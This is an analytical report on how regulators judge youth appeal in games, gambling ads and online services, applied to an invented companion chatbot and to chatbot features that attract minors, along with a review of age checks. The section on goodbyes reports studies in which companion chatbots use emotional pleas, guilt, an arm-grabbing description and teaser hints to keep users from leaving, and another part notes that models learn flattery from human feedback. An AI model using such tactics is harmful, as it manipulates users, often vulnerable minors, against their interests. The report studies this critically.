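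Epic settled, so no court ruled on whether Fortnite was directed to children. It agreed to pay $275 million, which the FTC described as its largest penalty ever for a rule violation. Epic also had to turn off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers, and to delete data it had collected unlawfully, unless parents consented or the user gave an age of 13 or over on a neutral form. The order did not require Epic to change the bus, the costumes or the cartoon style. COPPA regulates what a company does with children's data, so a company can keep the features that attract them.

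### Genshin Impact

The FTC's case against the maker of Genshin Impact relied more on design and marketing. Genshin Impact is a free fantasy game in the style of a Japanese cartoon, released in September 2020. Its publisher, Cognosphere, which trades as HoYoverse, makes money mainly by selling players "loot boxes", mystery prizes that may include a desirable character.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief*, filed on 17 January 2025, described characters in a game who look or sound like children. One is Paimon, a guide whose face is the game's app store icon. A search advertisement showed three more under the slogan "Cute Force", decorated with a heart, a pawprint and a clover that look as if a child drew them.

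The company also paid popular video makers to promote the game, and recorded in its planning documents which of them were known for Minecraft or Roblox, two games popular with children. In 2021 it paid more than $100,000 for two short videos by Alia Shelesh, known online as SSSniperWolf, who had twice won "favorite gamer" at the Nickelodeon Kids' Choice Awards. Other paid video makers took part in a hide-and-seek event inside the game.

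HoYoverse's terms of service claimed to bar children, but the company had no age gate. After it learned of the FTC's investigation, it added a notice in December 2022 that its services were "not marketed to, or intended for, children". The government did not accept the terms as a defence. It argued that the game's features and promotion still met the COPPA test, and that the company had kept collecting data from some users after seeing posts in which they said they were under 13.

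The evidence of appeal was thinner than in the Fortnite case. The government stated that a substantial number of children played, but the passage on child appeal included no survey or estimate of what share of players they were. Many adults like Japanese animation, and many teenagers watch Minecraft videos. The planning documents are therefore the most persuasive evidence, because they show that the company noted whose audiences it was paying to reach. Still, a connection to Minecraft does not prove that the company wanted viewers under 13.

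HoYoverse also settled, for $20 million, about 0.5% of the more than $4 billion the game had earned from in-game sales. Under the order the FTC announced, the company may not sell loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent. It must also disclose the odds, let players buy loot boxes directly with real money, and delete data from children under 13 unless their parents agree to let the company keep it.

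The commissioners voted 5–0 to send the case to the Justice Department but disagreed about the loot boxes. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson fully supported the COPPA charge, partly because the company had not tried to tell adults from children. He opposed the charge that marketing loot boxes to children and teenagers was itself unfair, and wrote that no precedent held that marketing breaks the law "when it is too enticing". He did not rule out that targeting minors with something like a virtual slot machine could be unlawful, if the agency had strong evidence.

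COPPA doesn't require the FTC to show that the attractive features harmed anyone, because collecting the data without consent is the violation. To challenge the attraction itself, the FTC must use its general power over unfair practices, as it did with Joe Camel, and show that the attraction causes substantial injury. That power is also its main option for teenagers, whom COPPA doesn't cover. The FTC used it successfully against Epic's default chat settings, where it had reports of bullying and sexual harassment by strangers, but it had no comparable evidence of harm from the school bus.

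### From "particular" to "strong" appeal in gambling advertisements

British advertising regulators judge the content of gambling advertisements directly. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the codes, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on possible breaches. Until October 2022, the codes banned gambling advertisements with "particular" appeal to under-18s, meaning those likely to appeal more to under-18s than to adults. Like the American spirits code, this rule allowed content that teenagers and adults enjoyed equally.

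The new rule prohibits "strong" appeal. CAP says this covers content if there is a "reasonable case" that it might unduly attract under-18s' attention. The ASA's *New content restrictions on gambling and lotteries ads* explains that adults' opinion of the content no longer matters. A famous footballer with as many adult fans as young ones could have passed the old test but would probably fail the new one.

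In October 2025, CAP updated its guidance to include a rough threshold for celebrities and athletes. RPC's *CAP and BCAP strengthen under-18 protections for gambling and lotteries advertising* reports that 100,000 social media followers under 18 is a warning sign, but a person with fewer may still be too risky, and one with more may be acceptable in a context with low appeal to minors. CAP also warns that the true number of young followers is probably higher than the platforms' figures, because some users misreport their ages.

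The rule does not apply where an advertiser can essentially guarantee that under-18s will not see the advertisement. Self-declared ages on social media don't provide that guarantee. Mishcon de Reya's *ASA Ruling Tracker* describes a ruling in which the ASA wanted stronger evidence of age, such as a marketing list checked against payment or credit records. The ASA also uses AI to scan advertisements for breaches, whereas the alcohol industry's boards wait for a complaint.

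A dispute over the bookmaker Ladbrokes shows how uncertain the content test can be. Ladbrokes advertised a rewards scheme with tokens called "Ladbucks". On 11 June 2025 the ASA upheld a complaint that the name would appeal strongly to under-18s, a ruling it later reversed on appeal. It had reasoned that the name, the pictures of coins, and the references to a store and an arcade were likely to remind under-18s of V-Bucks and Robux, the currencies of Fortnite and Roblox, according to MediaWrites' *ASA reverses Ladbrokes Ladbucks ruling on appeal*.

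Ladbrokes asked for a review. According to the ASA's *LC International Ltd*, it argued that "bucks" is ordinary slang for money, that players can't buy Ladbucks but must buy V-Bucks and Robux, and that only logged-in, age-verified adults could use the tokens. On 15 April 2026 the ASA replaced its ruling and cleared the advertisements. According to Wiggin's *Ladbucks ads cleared on appeal*, the ASA still accepted that V-Bucks and Robux are strongly associated with youth culture. The outcome therefore depended on whether the Ladbucks name and tokens were similar enough to them. CAP's guidance allows generic pictures of gambling products if they don't invite obvious comparisons with games popular among under-18s.

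Both rulings applied the same rule to the same advertisements. A survey asking 14-year-olds what "Ladbucks" made them think of might have settled the matter, and it would have cost little compared with ten months of argument.

### "Likely to be accessed by children"

The UK's Children's Code sets standards for how online services handle the data of users under 18, such as keeping privacy settings high by default. It has the lowest threshold of any test here because it covers services "likely to be accessed by children", whether or not they are meant for children. In September 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator responsible for the Code, clarified that this includes adult-only services if a significant number of children are likely to use them.

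"Significant" means less than it seems to. In the ICO's *'Likely to be accessed' by children*, it means more than a trivial number, and children need not be a large share of the users. The ICO has declined to set a figure, arguing that the right one depends on the size of the service and the risk its data processing poses. Among the factors it lists are:

- the number of child users, as a share of all UK users or of all UK children;
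- complaints from parents and others about children using the service;
- attractive design, including cartoons, incentives to take part and game-like features;
- whether children use similar services;
- how the company markets the service, and whether it sells related toys.

The service has to assess itself, record its reasoning and be able to justify it. Under COPPA, by contrast, the FTC has to build the case. A company that never looked at its users' ages can't use ignorance as a defense, because failing to make an adequate assessment may itself break its accountability duties.

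The ICO illustrates the test with invented services. It warns that the numbers in these examples are not benchmarks, but they give an idea of the scale.

| Invented service | Evidence of minors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dating site, 18+, 2 million monthly users | Over 50,000 users aged 15 to 17 (about 2.5%) | In scope, so it adopts strong age checks |
| Dating site for over-50s, 200,000 monthly users | Under 20 a month (0.01%) | Out of scope |
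| Social media site, 18+, over 300,000 monthly users | Software flags 1–3% of logged-in users as underage; cartoons and emojis | In scope, so it puts risky functions behind an age check |
| Video game, 18+, cartoon animation | Many complaints from parents about purchases | In scope, so it restricts risky data processing |
| Pornography site with strong age checks | 8,000 children reach the age page and get no further | Out of scope |

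An adult service within the Code's scope can either apply the Code's standards to all users, in proportion to the risk, or keep minors out with an effective age check, in which case the Code stops applying. Self-declaration of age is unlikely to be enough. COPPA is less strict and allows a mixed-audience service to rely on the date of birth a visitor enters.

The test's weakness is its breadth. The threshold is low and has no number, so a small company can't be sure whether 50 teenage users put it in scope, and its safest response may be to check the age of every adult. The ICO tries to reduce this burden by considering risk. In another of its examples, an online game played by secondary school pupils doesn't have to do anything more, because its data practices already meet the Code.

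### An invented companion app

Suppose a company offers a companion chatbot app called Mochi. The app stores rate it 18+, and new users enter a date of birth that nobody checks. The characters have oversized eyes, and one is a talking fox. Users who chat every day earn new outfits for the character, and missing a day ends the streak. Mochi has a million monthly users, and an outside survey finds that 20% are under 18. About 10,000 of these 200,000 minors are under 13, and the rest are teenagers. The company's plans mention only customers aged 18 to 30, and the drawings are as popular with adults as with teenagers.

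Most of the rules so far do not cover companion apps, so the table applies them as if they did. It counts anyone under 18 as a minor, except for COPPA.

| Test | Rule | Verdict on Mochi | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Ban on targeting minors in the cigarette settlement | Probably passes | No plan or data shows that the company knew |
| Audience | 26.2% cap (US alcohol codes) | Passes | 20% are minors |
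| Audience | 15% cap (Reynolds in 2004, Juul in 2022) | Fails | 20% are minors |
| Content | Cartoon ban in the cigarette settlement | Fails | A fox that talks |
| Content | "Particular" appeal (UK gambling, before October 2022) | Passes | Adults like it just as much |
| Content | "Strong" appeal (UK gambling, now) | Probably fails | Many teenagers like it |
| Content, audience and intent | "Directed to children" (COPPA) | Unclear, probably passes | Only 1% are under 13 |
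| Foreseeable use | "Likely to be accessed" (UK Children's Code) | In scope | 200,000 minors, and no effective age check |

Mochi fails the stricter audience cap but passes the looser one. The result also depends on who counts as a minor. Alcohol codes include everyone under 21, so if another 7% of Mochi's users were aged 18 to 20, it would fail the looser cap too.

A court could reach a different finding on Mochi's intent even if the app stayed the same. Suppose the company bought software to estimate its users' ages and learned that 20% were minors. If it then carried on as before, a court following the Reynolds ruling could find that it intended to reach them. The company would also risk having actual knowledge, under COPPA, that particular users were under 13. Its lawyers might well advise against buying the software. The Children's Code gives the opposite incentive, because the company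 has to justify its conclusion about minors whether or not it has estimated its users' ages.

The outcome under COPPA is the hardest to predict. The talking fox and the streak rewards could count as an animated character and a child-oriented incentive, and the 18+ rating would not rule out a finding against the company. But adults like the drawings, and the company plans to market to adults. An advertisement on a cartoon channel, or a plush fox for six-year-olds, would make the FTC's case much stronger. Even then, COPPA would not apply to the 15-year-olds.

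Streak rewards make little difference to most of these decisions. The cartoon ban doesn't cover them, and an audience cap would affect them only indirectly, if they drew in enough minors. COPPA's factors include incentives and the ICO's include game-like features, but under both, a streak is only evidence of who the service attracts, and the company could keep it after complying.

If Mochi's maker added an effective age check and the share of minors fell from 20% to 0.01%, the app would pass both audience caps, and the Children's Code would probably stop applying. The "strong" appeal rule would not apply either, if the check reliably kept minors from seeing the fox. Of the rules in the table, only the cigarette settlement's cartoon ban would still require the company to remove the fox, even for adults who like it.

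## Which chatbot features attract minors

Some chatbot features attract minors, some keep them using the product, and some do both. Mochi's talking fox appears in the app store, where a 14-year-old can see it before downloading the app. The app's streak rewards matter only to someone who already chats there every day. The youth-appeal tests for cigarettes, alcohol and gambling concern what draws a minor to a product, while most chatbot laws limit what happens once the minor is using it.

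| Feature | When a minor meets it | Best evidence from minors |
|---|---|---|
| Known characters | Before signing up | Favourites that minors named online |
| Avatars and voices | Before signing up | None that isolates them |
| Role-play | In the first chat | Minors' own posts |
| Warmth and flattery | In the first chat | One experiment, using written transcripts |
| Memory | In later chats | Requests for more of it |
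| Messages the bot sends first | After leaving the app | Individual accounts |
| Rewards and streaks | After a few days | None that isolates them |
| Pleas not to leave | On saying goodbye | None, as the experiments tested only adults |

### Known characters

To make a character on Character.AI, a user writes a name, a greeting and, optionally, a longer description. A language model then uses this text to answer in that role. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) covers about three million characters collected between July 2024 and January 2025. Only a third had a long description, and 4% had the most detailed kind of definition. For the rest, the model must rely largely on what it learned in training about, for example, a famous anime villain, so anyone can make a passable copy of a well-known character in a few minutes.

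Lee and Joseph linked at least a quarter of the 2.1 million English-language characters they analysed to a known fictional world or real celebrity. By a looser count, the share was 54%. Animated series, including anime, accounted for 39% of the chats with such characters, and video games for 17%. The most popular character, with 457 million chats, was Scaramouche from Genshin Impact, the game that US authorities accused of attracting children. Six of the top ten characters come from anime or games, and the others include a bully called Alice and a psychologist.

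These figures cover users of all ages. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) came closer to showing what minors choose by reading 4,172 introductions that users had posted on Character.AI's official server on Discord, a chat service. Half of the users gave an age of 13 to 17 and a third gave none. Of those who gave an age, three-quarters were minors, including 22 children under 13. Nobody checked the ages, and fans who introduce themselves on Discord are probably younger than the average user, so these proportions are a poor guide to Character.AI's users as a whole.

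Most of the favourite characters that users mentioned came from games, anime and other fiction, and minors' favourites changed with what they were watching. One user's favourite was from the animated series *Murder Drones* in November 2024 and from the Cookie Run games three months later. A regulator that listed the characters that attract minors would have to keep revising the list. However, the most popular 1.6% of the characters in Lee and Joseph's sample received over 80% of the chats, so a reviewer could cover most chats by checking a small share of the characters.

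Blake and colleagues also noted characters from preschool programmes, such as Dora the Explorer and Cocomelon. A content test would easily catch Dora, but none of the ten most popular characters comes from a preschool programme, and those characters are harder to judge. Ghost, for example, ranks fifth and comes from *Call of Duty*, a shooting game with an adult rating, yet 9.5% of the minors on the Discord server named the game as a favourite.

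Some chatbot characters are minors. *Caught in a Mafia Romance (2026)* examined two samples of Character.AI characters, one of popular characters and one general. Among descriptions that gave an age, 21% in the popular sample and 28% in the general sample included someone aged 13 to 17. Most descriptions gave no age, so these made up only about 5% of each full sample. The paper presents the finding as a sign that many users were young, but adults could also have written these characters, and school is a common setting for fiction.

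All these data come from before November 2025, when Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors.

### Role-play

The model can continue a conversation as a script, with dialogue and stage directions, and the user replies in the same way, often as an invented person. Many "characters" are narrators who play a whole cast. Blake and colleagues found that 59% of the minors had made at least one character. A 14-year-old had created a troupe of travelling actors, and others used the chats to find ideas for stories they published on Wattpad, a fiction site.

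The researchers sorted the characters into seven types, including the Soother, for comforting the user; the Narrator; the Trickster, for taboo jokes; and the Dark Soul, for sad or violent stories. Many of these minors seem to be drawn to the characters more as they would be to a video game than to a friend, and 37% of them listed Roblox as a favourite game.

Blake and colleagues also read 148 posts in which minors described their characters or asked for changes. Some objected that characters made romantic advances, even when the user was playing a child or a sibling. Others wanted weaker filters on violence. A feature rule that blocked romance might therefore make the service more attractive to some minors. But these were public posts on the company's own server, and minors who enjoyed the romance had little reason to write one.

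### Avatars and voices

A voice feature turns the model's text into speech and the user's speech into text. An avatar adds a moving figure. Blake and colleagues point out that Character.AI's animated characters, which speak and sing, let children chat before they can type.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI with a law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, in the winter of 2025–26. Replika gives the user a three-dimensional figure with facial expressions, a choice of clothes and a room containing a guitar and a telescope. Indicator, a news site, reports that 14 of 30 companion apps in one study let the user model a companion on a photograph of a real person. Some minors on the Discord server were already chatting with characters based on a crush or a best friend, so companions made from photographs might interest them too.

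None of this separates the effect of a face or voice from everything else in the app. Researchers would have to offer minors the same chatbot with and without that feature to isolate its effect.

### How companion apps advertise

Companion apps mostly advertise a relationship with the chatbot. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the research company DeepSee analysed app store listings and found that companion apps use "character", "girlfriend" and "friend" in their titles, and "emotional support" in their descriptions, more often than other AI apps do. Rauh, Dheoráin and colleagues (2026) define the category as apps marketed for companionship, which excludes ChatGPT. According to BEUC, Character.AI once promised "AI that feels alive" but now emphasises imagination and creativity.

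Indicator found thousands of sexually explicit or suggestive paid advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and other Meta products, some of them for AI girlfriend apps. In the UK, the Advertising Standards Authority ruled against an advertisement for Candy AI that invited users to create and "control" a perfect girlfriend, with a choice of realistic or anime-style looks. It cited rules on social responsibility, offence and harmful gender stereotypes.

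An advertisement like this might attract a 15-year-old boy as strongly as a 25-year-old man, but it looks nothing like the Santa Claus and Easter Bunny examples in the American spirits code. To apply an audience cap instead, a regulator would need Meta's figures on who saw the advertisement.

Fans also promote the characters without being paid. Minors share characters and funny conversations on TikTok. One 15-year-old on the Discord server found Alice the Bully through a YouTube video, with over 800,000 views, in which someone tries to bully her back. The Juul settlement banned paid influencers, but a similar rule for chatbots would not cover unpaid fan videos.

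### Warmth and flattery

Developers train a language model partly on human feedback, rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. People tend to like agreement, so the model can learn to flatter, as California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) explains in its analysis of a chatbot bill. A company can also instruct the model to be affectionate.

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested how a chatbot's warm style affects young adolescents. They recruited 284 US parent-child pairs online, with children aged 11 to 15. Parents and children each read two short conversations, in random order, in which a chatbot advised a pupil whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In the "relational" version, the chatbot wrote in the first person, expressed sympathy and promised, "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the "transparent" version, it gave similar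 advice in an impersonal tone and mentioned that AI has no feelings.

| Choice | Adolescents | Parents, choosing for their child |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

The percentages leave out the 31 adolescents who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. When they are included, about 60% of the adolescents preferred the relational style. On five-point scales, the adolescents also rated it as more human-like (4.03 against 3.30) and emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83).

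Kim and colleagues concluded that the adolescents found both styles similarly helpful, which suggests that a company could make a chatbot less warm without making it less useful. The evidence that the two were similarly helpful is weak. The relational chatbot scored 4.29 for helpfulness and the other scored 3.88, a wider gap than the one for trust, which the researchers did treat as real. In their statistical model, which adjusted for characteristics such as age, the trust gap was significant and the helpfulness gap fell just short of significance.

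Adolescents who preferred the relational style had, on average, more anxiety and worse family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one. The anxiety gap was 6.4 points on a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation. So a warm style may appeal most to the children regulators worry about most, though the study can't show whether their difficulties caused the preference.

The adolescents read the conversations but never talked to either chatbot, so the experiment measured first impressions. It can't show whether a warm chatbot would keep them chatting for weeks. The two versions also differed in several ways, so the preference could come from the sympathy, the promise of support or the missing reminder about feelings. 58% of the adolescents had already used a companion app, so they may have been more comfortable with chatbots than most children their age.

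### Memory, messages and rewards

A language model by itself keeps nothing between conversations, so a chatbot service creates memory by storing earlier messages, or notes on them, and putting the relevant parts back into the model's input. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so characters forget the plot of a long story. Minors on the Discord server complained about this and asked for better memory. Memory may also make it harder for users to switch to a rival chatbot that lacks their history. Under the California bill, memory would be off for children unless a parent agreed to it.

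A chatbot company's software can send messages that seem to come from a character, for instance when the user has been away for a few days. BEUC's testers, posing as a user who had asked for advice about a violent relationship, received reminder emails and follow-up messages from Character.AI after a period of inactivity. Blake and colleagues say that Character.AI also sent users emails from characters that were new to them, to get them to try more characters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a mother who found several emails from the service on her daughter's phone in 2024 while trying to learn why the girl was having panic attacks. None of these sources measured how many users such messages bring back.

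Rewards and streaks are ordinary software around the chatbot. Replika awards points for every message, with more for longer ones, and the companion's level rises with the total. It also gives coins and gems for daily logins, which users can spend on the companion's looks and personality. Blake and colleagues mention another app, Tolans, which has streaks, points and a planet for the character to walk around. Many minors already play games with similar features, which is a reason to expect these to work. BEUC's testers documented Replika's rewards with an adult persona and did not measure how the rewards affected use.

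### Saying goodbye

Researchers have measured emotional appeals to departing users more carefully than other tactics for keeping users, though only with adults. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first tested how six popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional appeals to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Character.AI's rate was 26.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, which shows that a companion chatbot doesn't have to use this tactic.

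They then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, whose average age was 42. Each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A kind farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
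| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A complaint that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A plea that it needed the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

The hint kept people chatting out of curiosity rather than enjoyment, while the other replies made some users angry enough to answer back. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving. In a second experiment, with 1,160 adults, the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after 15 minutes, so its effect does not depend on a long attachment.

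In a final experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the replies and said how they would react. The plea and the arm-grabbing made them more likely to say they would stop using the app or warn others about it. The hint, which had kept people longest, had neither effect. The most effective tactic therefore can't be expected to lose companies customers, and a regulator who waits for complaints may never hear about it.

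Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, argues that adolescents are especially vulnerable to this kind of design because the brain's response to social reward develops well before impulse control. That is plausible, but she says impulse control matures in the mid-twenties, so her argument also covers 20-year-olds and does not by itself support a limit at 18. Teenagers might also be quicker to close the app when a chatbot is needy, since many of the adults stayed to answer politely.

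### Accounts that pose as minors

Several organisations have signed up to chatbots as minors and recorded the replies. *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), by the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, describes 50 hours of Character.AI chats by adults using accounts registered to children. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots a child safety risk, parental groups report*, the testers counted 669 sexual, manipulative, violent or racist interactions, about one every four and a half minutes.

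Torney (2025) told a US Senate hearing that Common Sense Media and a mental health laboratory at Stanford's medical school had tested chatbots using accounts modelled on teenagers. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that Character.AI, Nomi and Replika were unsafe for anyone under 18. The organisation also tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with teen accounts and found that they missed warning signs of mental illness.

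BEUC's results were more mixed. Only one of its three invented users was a minor, a girl called Anna who used Snapchat's My AI. The chatbot refused to flirt with her, even when the tester persisted, and directed her to trusted adults and crisis services. But it ended some conversations abruptly when she was in distress.

Such tests can show that a chatbot will behave badly with a user registered as 14, which may be all a regulator needs to enforce a feature rule. They are weak evidence of youth appeal, because the testers are adults doing a job and will keep chatting even if the character is dull. The number of bad replies also depends on which characters they pick and what they type, so 669 in 50 hours is not an estimate of what a typical teenager sees. Many of the minors on the Discord server were acting out adventure stories. BEUC acknowledges that an invented user may make the risks look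 larger or smaller than they are, and that the same message can get a different answer next time.

Testers could learn more by sending the same messages from an account registered to an adult. If the replies matched, the company's protections for minors would be making no difference. But this comparison would not show how minors and adults respond to the chatbot, which is what a youth-appeal test concerns.

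### Minors compared with adults

Under the American spirits code and the UK's old gambling rule, the test is whether something appeals more to minors than to adults. No study appears to have measured this for any of the chatbot features above. The usual figures on users' ages don't help much because they combine minors with young adults. Lee and Joseph cite an estimate that over half of Character.AI's users are 24 or younger, and the company has said that more than half belong to Generation Z or Generation Alpha, whose oldest members are in their late twenties.

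A test of "strong" appeal, like the UK's current gambling rule, requires evidence only about minors. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that a warm style appeals to them, and the favourites on Discord provide some that known characters do, at least among keen users.

Two of the research teams have already collected data that would allow a comparison between minors and adults. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, parents rated both chatbots on the same scales as their children, but the published analysis uses only the children's ratings. The parents' ratings would show whether adults also feel closer to the warm version, although parents thinking of their child may answer differently from a 25-year-old choosing a companion. Blake and colleagues collected introductions from 700 adults and 2,110 minors. Comparing the two groups' favourites would show whether anime characters attract minors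 more than adults.

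## What adults-only claims and age checks achieve

A company whose chatbot characters appeal to 14-year-olds can argue that its terms of use exclude them. The strength of that argument depends on whether the age limit changes who uses the product. A limit that relies on the user's word keeps out fewer minors than one enforced by an age check, but age checks still let some minors through and turn some adults away.

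### What the claim does by itself

An adults-only claim, such as an 18+ rating in an app store, can give parents a reason to look more closely before a child installs the app. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, cite research in which parents found age ratings on films and games useful for deciding what suited their children. They were less hopeful about shops, which generally ignored the ratings when selling to minors, and thought it too optimistic to expect minors to follow the ratings themselves.

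Some minors do obey age checks. One alcohol company's age page turned away 38% of visitors and presumably kept out some honest teenagers, though nobody knows how many visitors went back and entered an earlier birth year.

Where the company puts the claim also affects whether parents see it. Few parents will read the terms of use. They can see an app store's age rating before the download, but a child may use the same chatbot through a website, and usually only the child sees the age question on a sign-up page.

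An adults-only claim also lets a company blame a 15-year-old who entered a false birth date for breaking the rules, and the parents for not noticing. Regulators don't have to accept this argument. The US government sued the maker of Genshin Impact even though the game's terms barred children.

### Can an age limit make a product more tempting?

Forbidding something can make people want it more, a tendency psychologists call reactance. People who feel that a rule has taken away a freedom try to get it back, sometimes by choosing the forbidden thing. An 18+ label could therefore attract some of the minors it is meant to keep out.

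Nije Bijvank, Konijn and colleagues had 310 Dutch children and teenagers aged 7 to 17 read one-paragraph descriptions of 12 video games with varying age symbols and content warnings. Konijn said that stricter age labels made the games more attractive to both girls and boys, even at ages 7 and 8, according to Fox News' *Kids drawn to restricted video games*, a Reuters story. Participants who tended to defy rules were also more drawn to games with a violence label.

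Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the materials had caused this result. A single paragraph gives a child little to judge by except the label, and in two American experiments the researchers had printed the warnings in capitals between asterisks. They therefore showed 657 Dutch pupils the complete covers of real but little-known games and DVDs, with age symbols at their normal size. The pupils were aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15. Each pupil saw covers with no age symbol or with one for "all ages", 12 or 16, and rated their appeal on ten-point scales.

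The age symbols made no difference to how attractive pupils found the products. Pupils too young for the label gave an average score of 6.01, compared with 6.02 from those old enough and 6.00 from those who saw no symbol. The symbols had no effect even among the 270 pupils who scored above average for both defiance and thrill-seeking. Warnings about violence, sex and bad language made the products slightly less attractive to the younger group, who gave 6.12 with the warnings and 6.45 without.

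The sample was large enough to detect an effect as large as earlier experiments had found. But the strictest age label was 16, and the pupils rated the covers alone, without friends who might have praised a forbidden game.

Both Dutch results could be right, because participants in one study had little information besides the label, while in the other the label was a small part of a busy picture. An app store page, with its large images and small age rating, is more like Gosselt's covers. A screen that announces in large letters that a chatbot is for adults only is more like the paragraphs in the other study, and may tempt more minors. None of these experiments involved chatbots, but they give companies a reason to state their age limit plainly without emphasizing it.

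### Tobacco companies' advertisements against youth smoking

Cigarette companies went beyond labels and paid for advertisements telling young people not to smoke. Philip Morris ran its "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign on US television from 1998 to 2002, in which teenagers explained why they had decided not to smoke.

Farrelly, Healton and colleagues (2002), in *Getting to the truth*, used two telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds to compare the Philip Morris campaign with the independent "truth" campaign. Those who had seen the "truth" advertisements held stronger views against tobacco. Those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements generally did not, and were more open to smoking. However, teenagers already curious about smoking may pay more attention to advertisements about it, which would produce the same pattern.

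Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising*, avoided that problem by using television ratings from 75 media markets instead of teenagers' memories. They combined the ratings with school surveys of 103,172 students. Tobacco companies' advertisements for young people had little relation to smoking. But their advertisements for parents seemed to do harm among students in grades 10 and 12 (roughly ages 15 to 18), for whom each additional viewing was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month. From a starting rate of 20%, that would be a rise to about 22%.

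Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, followed 16,327 students in seven communities between 2000 and 2002. Students who recalled the Philip Morris campaign were more likely to say they would smoke soon, but no more likely to start. Over half of the original sample dropped out, and the researchers tried to correct for this with weights. One of Davis's co-authors worked for the foundation that ran a rival campaign.

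These studies are good evidence that the companies' campaigns failed to prevent smoking, and weaker evidence that they encouraged it. They also can't separate the effect of the age message from that of the rest of the advertisements. HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* quotes Wakefield's team contrasting the industry's emphasis on age 18 with public health programmes, which encourage people never to start. A 16-year-old who hears that smoking is for adults may take it up to seem more adult.

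A Philip Morris spokesman defended the advertisements aimed at parents by saying that many experts consider parents the greatest influence on whether children smoke. That may be true, but the claim draws attention away from the company's own marketing.

### How many minors claim to be adults

Ofcom, the UK's communications and online safety regulator, has commissioned surveys of children aged 8 to 17 who have a social media profile. Ofcom's *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022) reported that a third of them had a profile age of 18 or over. By August 2024 the share was 22%, according to Biometric Update's *Kids are bypassing weak age assurance measure in droves*. The series will have no newer figure because changes online have made the method unworkable, according to Ofcom's *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*.

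Some of these children had not claimed to be 18. An 8-year-old who claims to be 13 to join a social network will be listed as 18 when they are really 13. If a companion app lets users sign in with that account and relies on its listed age, the child can get into an adults-only service five years early.

The survey is also a poor guide to how often minors lie about their age on adults-only services. Most of the platforms it covered accept users from 13, so a 14-year-old could join without pretending to be an adult. On an 18+ companion app that relies on self-declaration, every minor with an account has given a false age.

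### What the chatbot companies do

The large chatbot companies now do more than ask users to declare their age, but their methods differ. Koh (2026) judged Anthropic the strictest of the companies she compared in August 2026 in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*, an analysis for Singapore's *Straits Times*. Anthropic requires an account to use its chatbot, Claude, looks for signs in users' activity that they are under 18, and disables the accounts of those it identifies.

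Google restricts what Gemini will do with registered users under 18. For example, Gemini isn't allowed to claim to be a person or to have human emotions. But anyone can talk to Gemini without a Google account. ChatGPT doesn't require an account either, so OpenAI has little information for estimating the age of a 15-year-old who never signs in.

OpenAI estimates registered users' ages from signals such as how long the account has existed and the times of day they are active, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). ITIF is a US technology think tank that opposes compulsory age checks. OpenAI moves suspected minors into the teen version, and an adult placed there by mistake can leave by taking a selfie for a face scan.

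Character.AI said in 2025 that it would combine its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service, to keep minors out of open-ended chat. Meta blocks teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves.

The companion apps that still rely on self-declaration may state a higher minimum age than ChatGPT, 18 rather than 13, but they do less to find out who is using them.

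### How an age check works

Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) covers the first months after UK rules on protecting children online took effect in July 2025. Ofcom accepts seven methods as capable of being highly effective, and self-declaration is not among them. The seven are photo identification, face estimation, credit card checks, open banking, mobile network checks, email-based estimation and digital identity services.

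To check a document, the service asks the user to photograph a passport or driving licence. Software reads the date of birth, then compares the document's photo with a selfie. A good system also uses liveness detection, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, because a child could otherwise hold up a photograph of an adult. Minors have tried fake driving licences that they generated online, according to the Age Verification Providers Association, the industry's trade body.

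Bank, card and mobile phone checks use records that another company already holds. A bank, for example, confirms to the chatbot company that a user is an adult, so the chatbot company doesn't need to see a passport.

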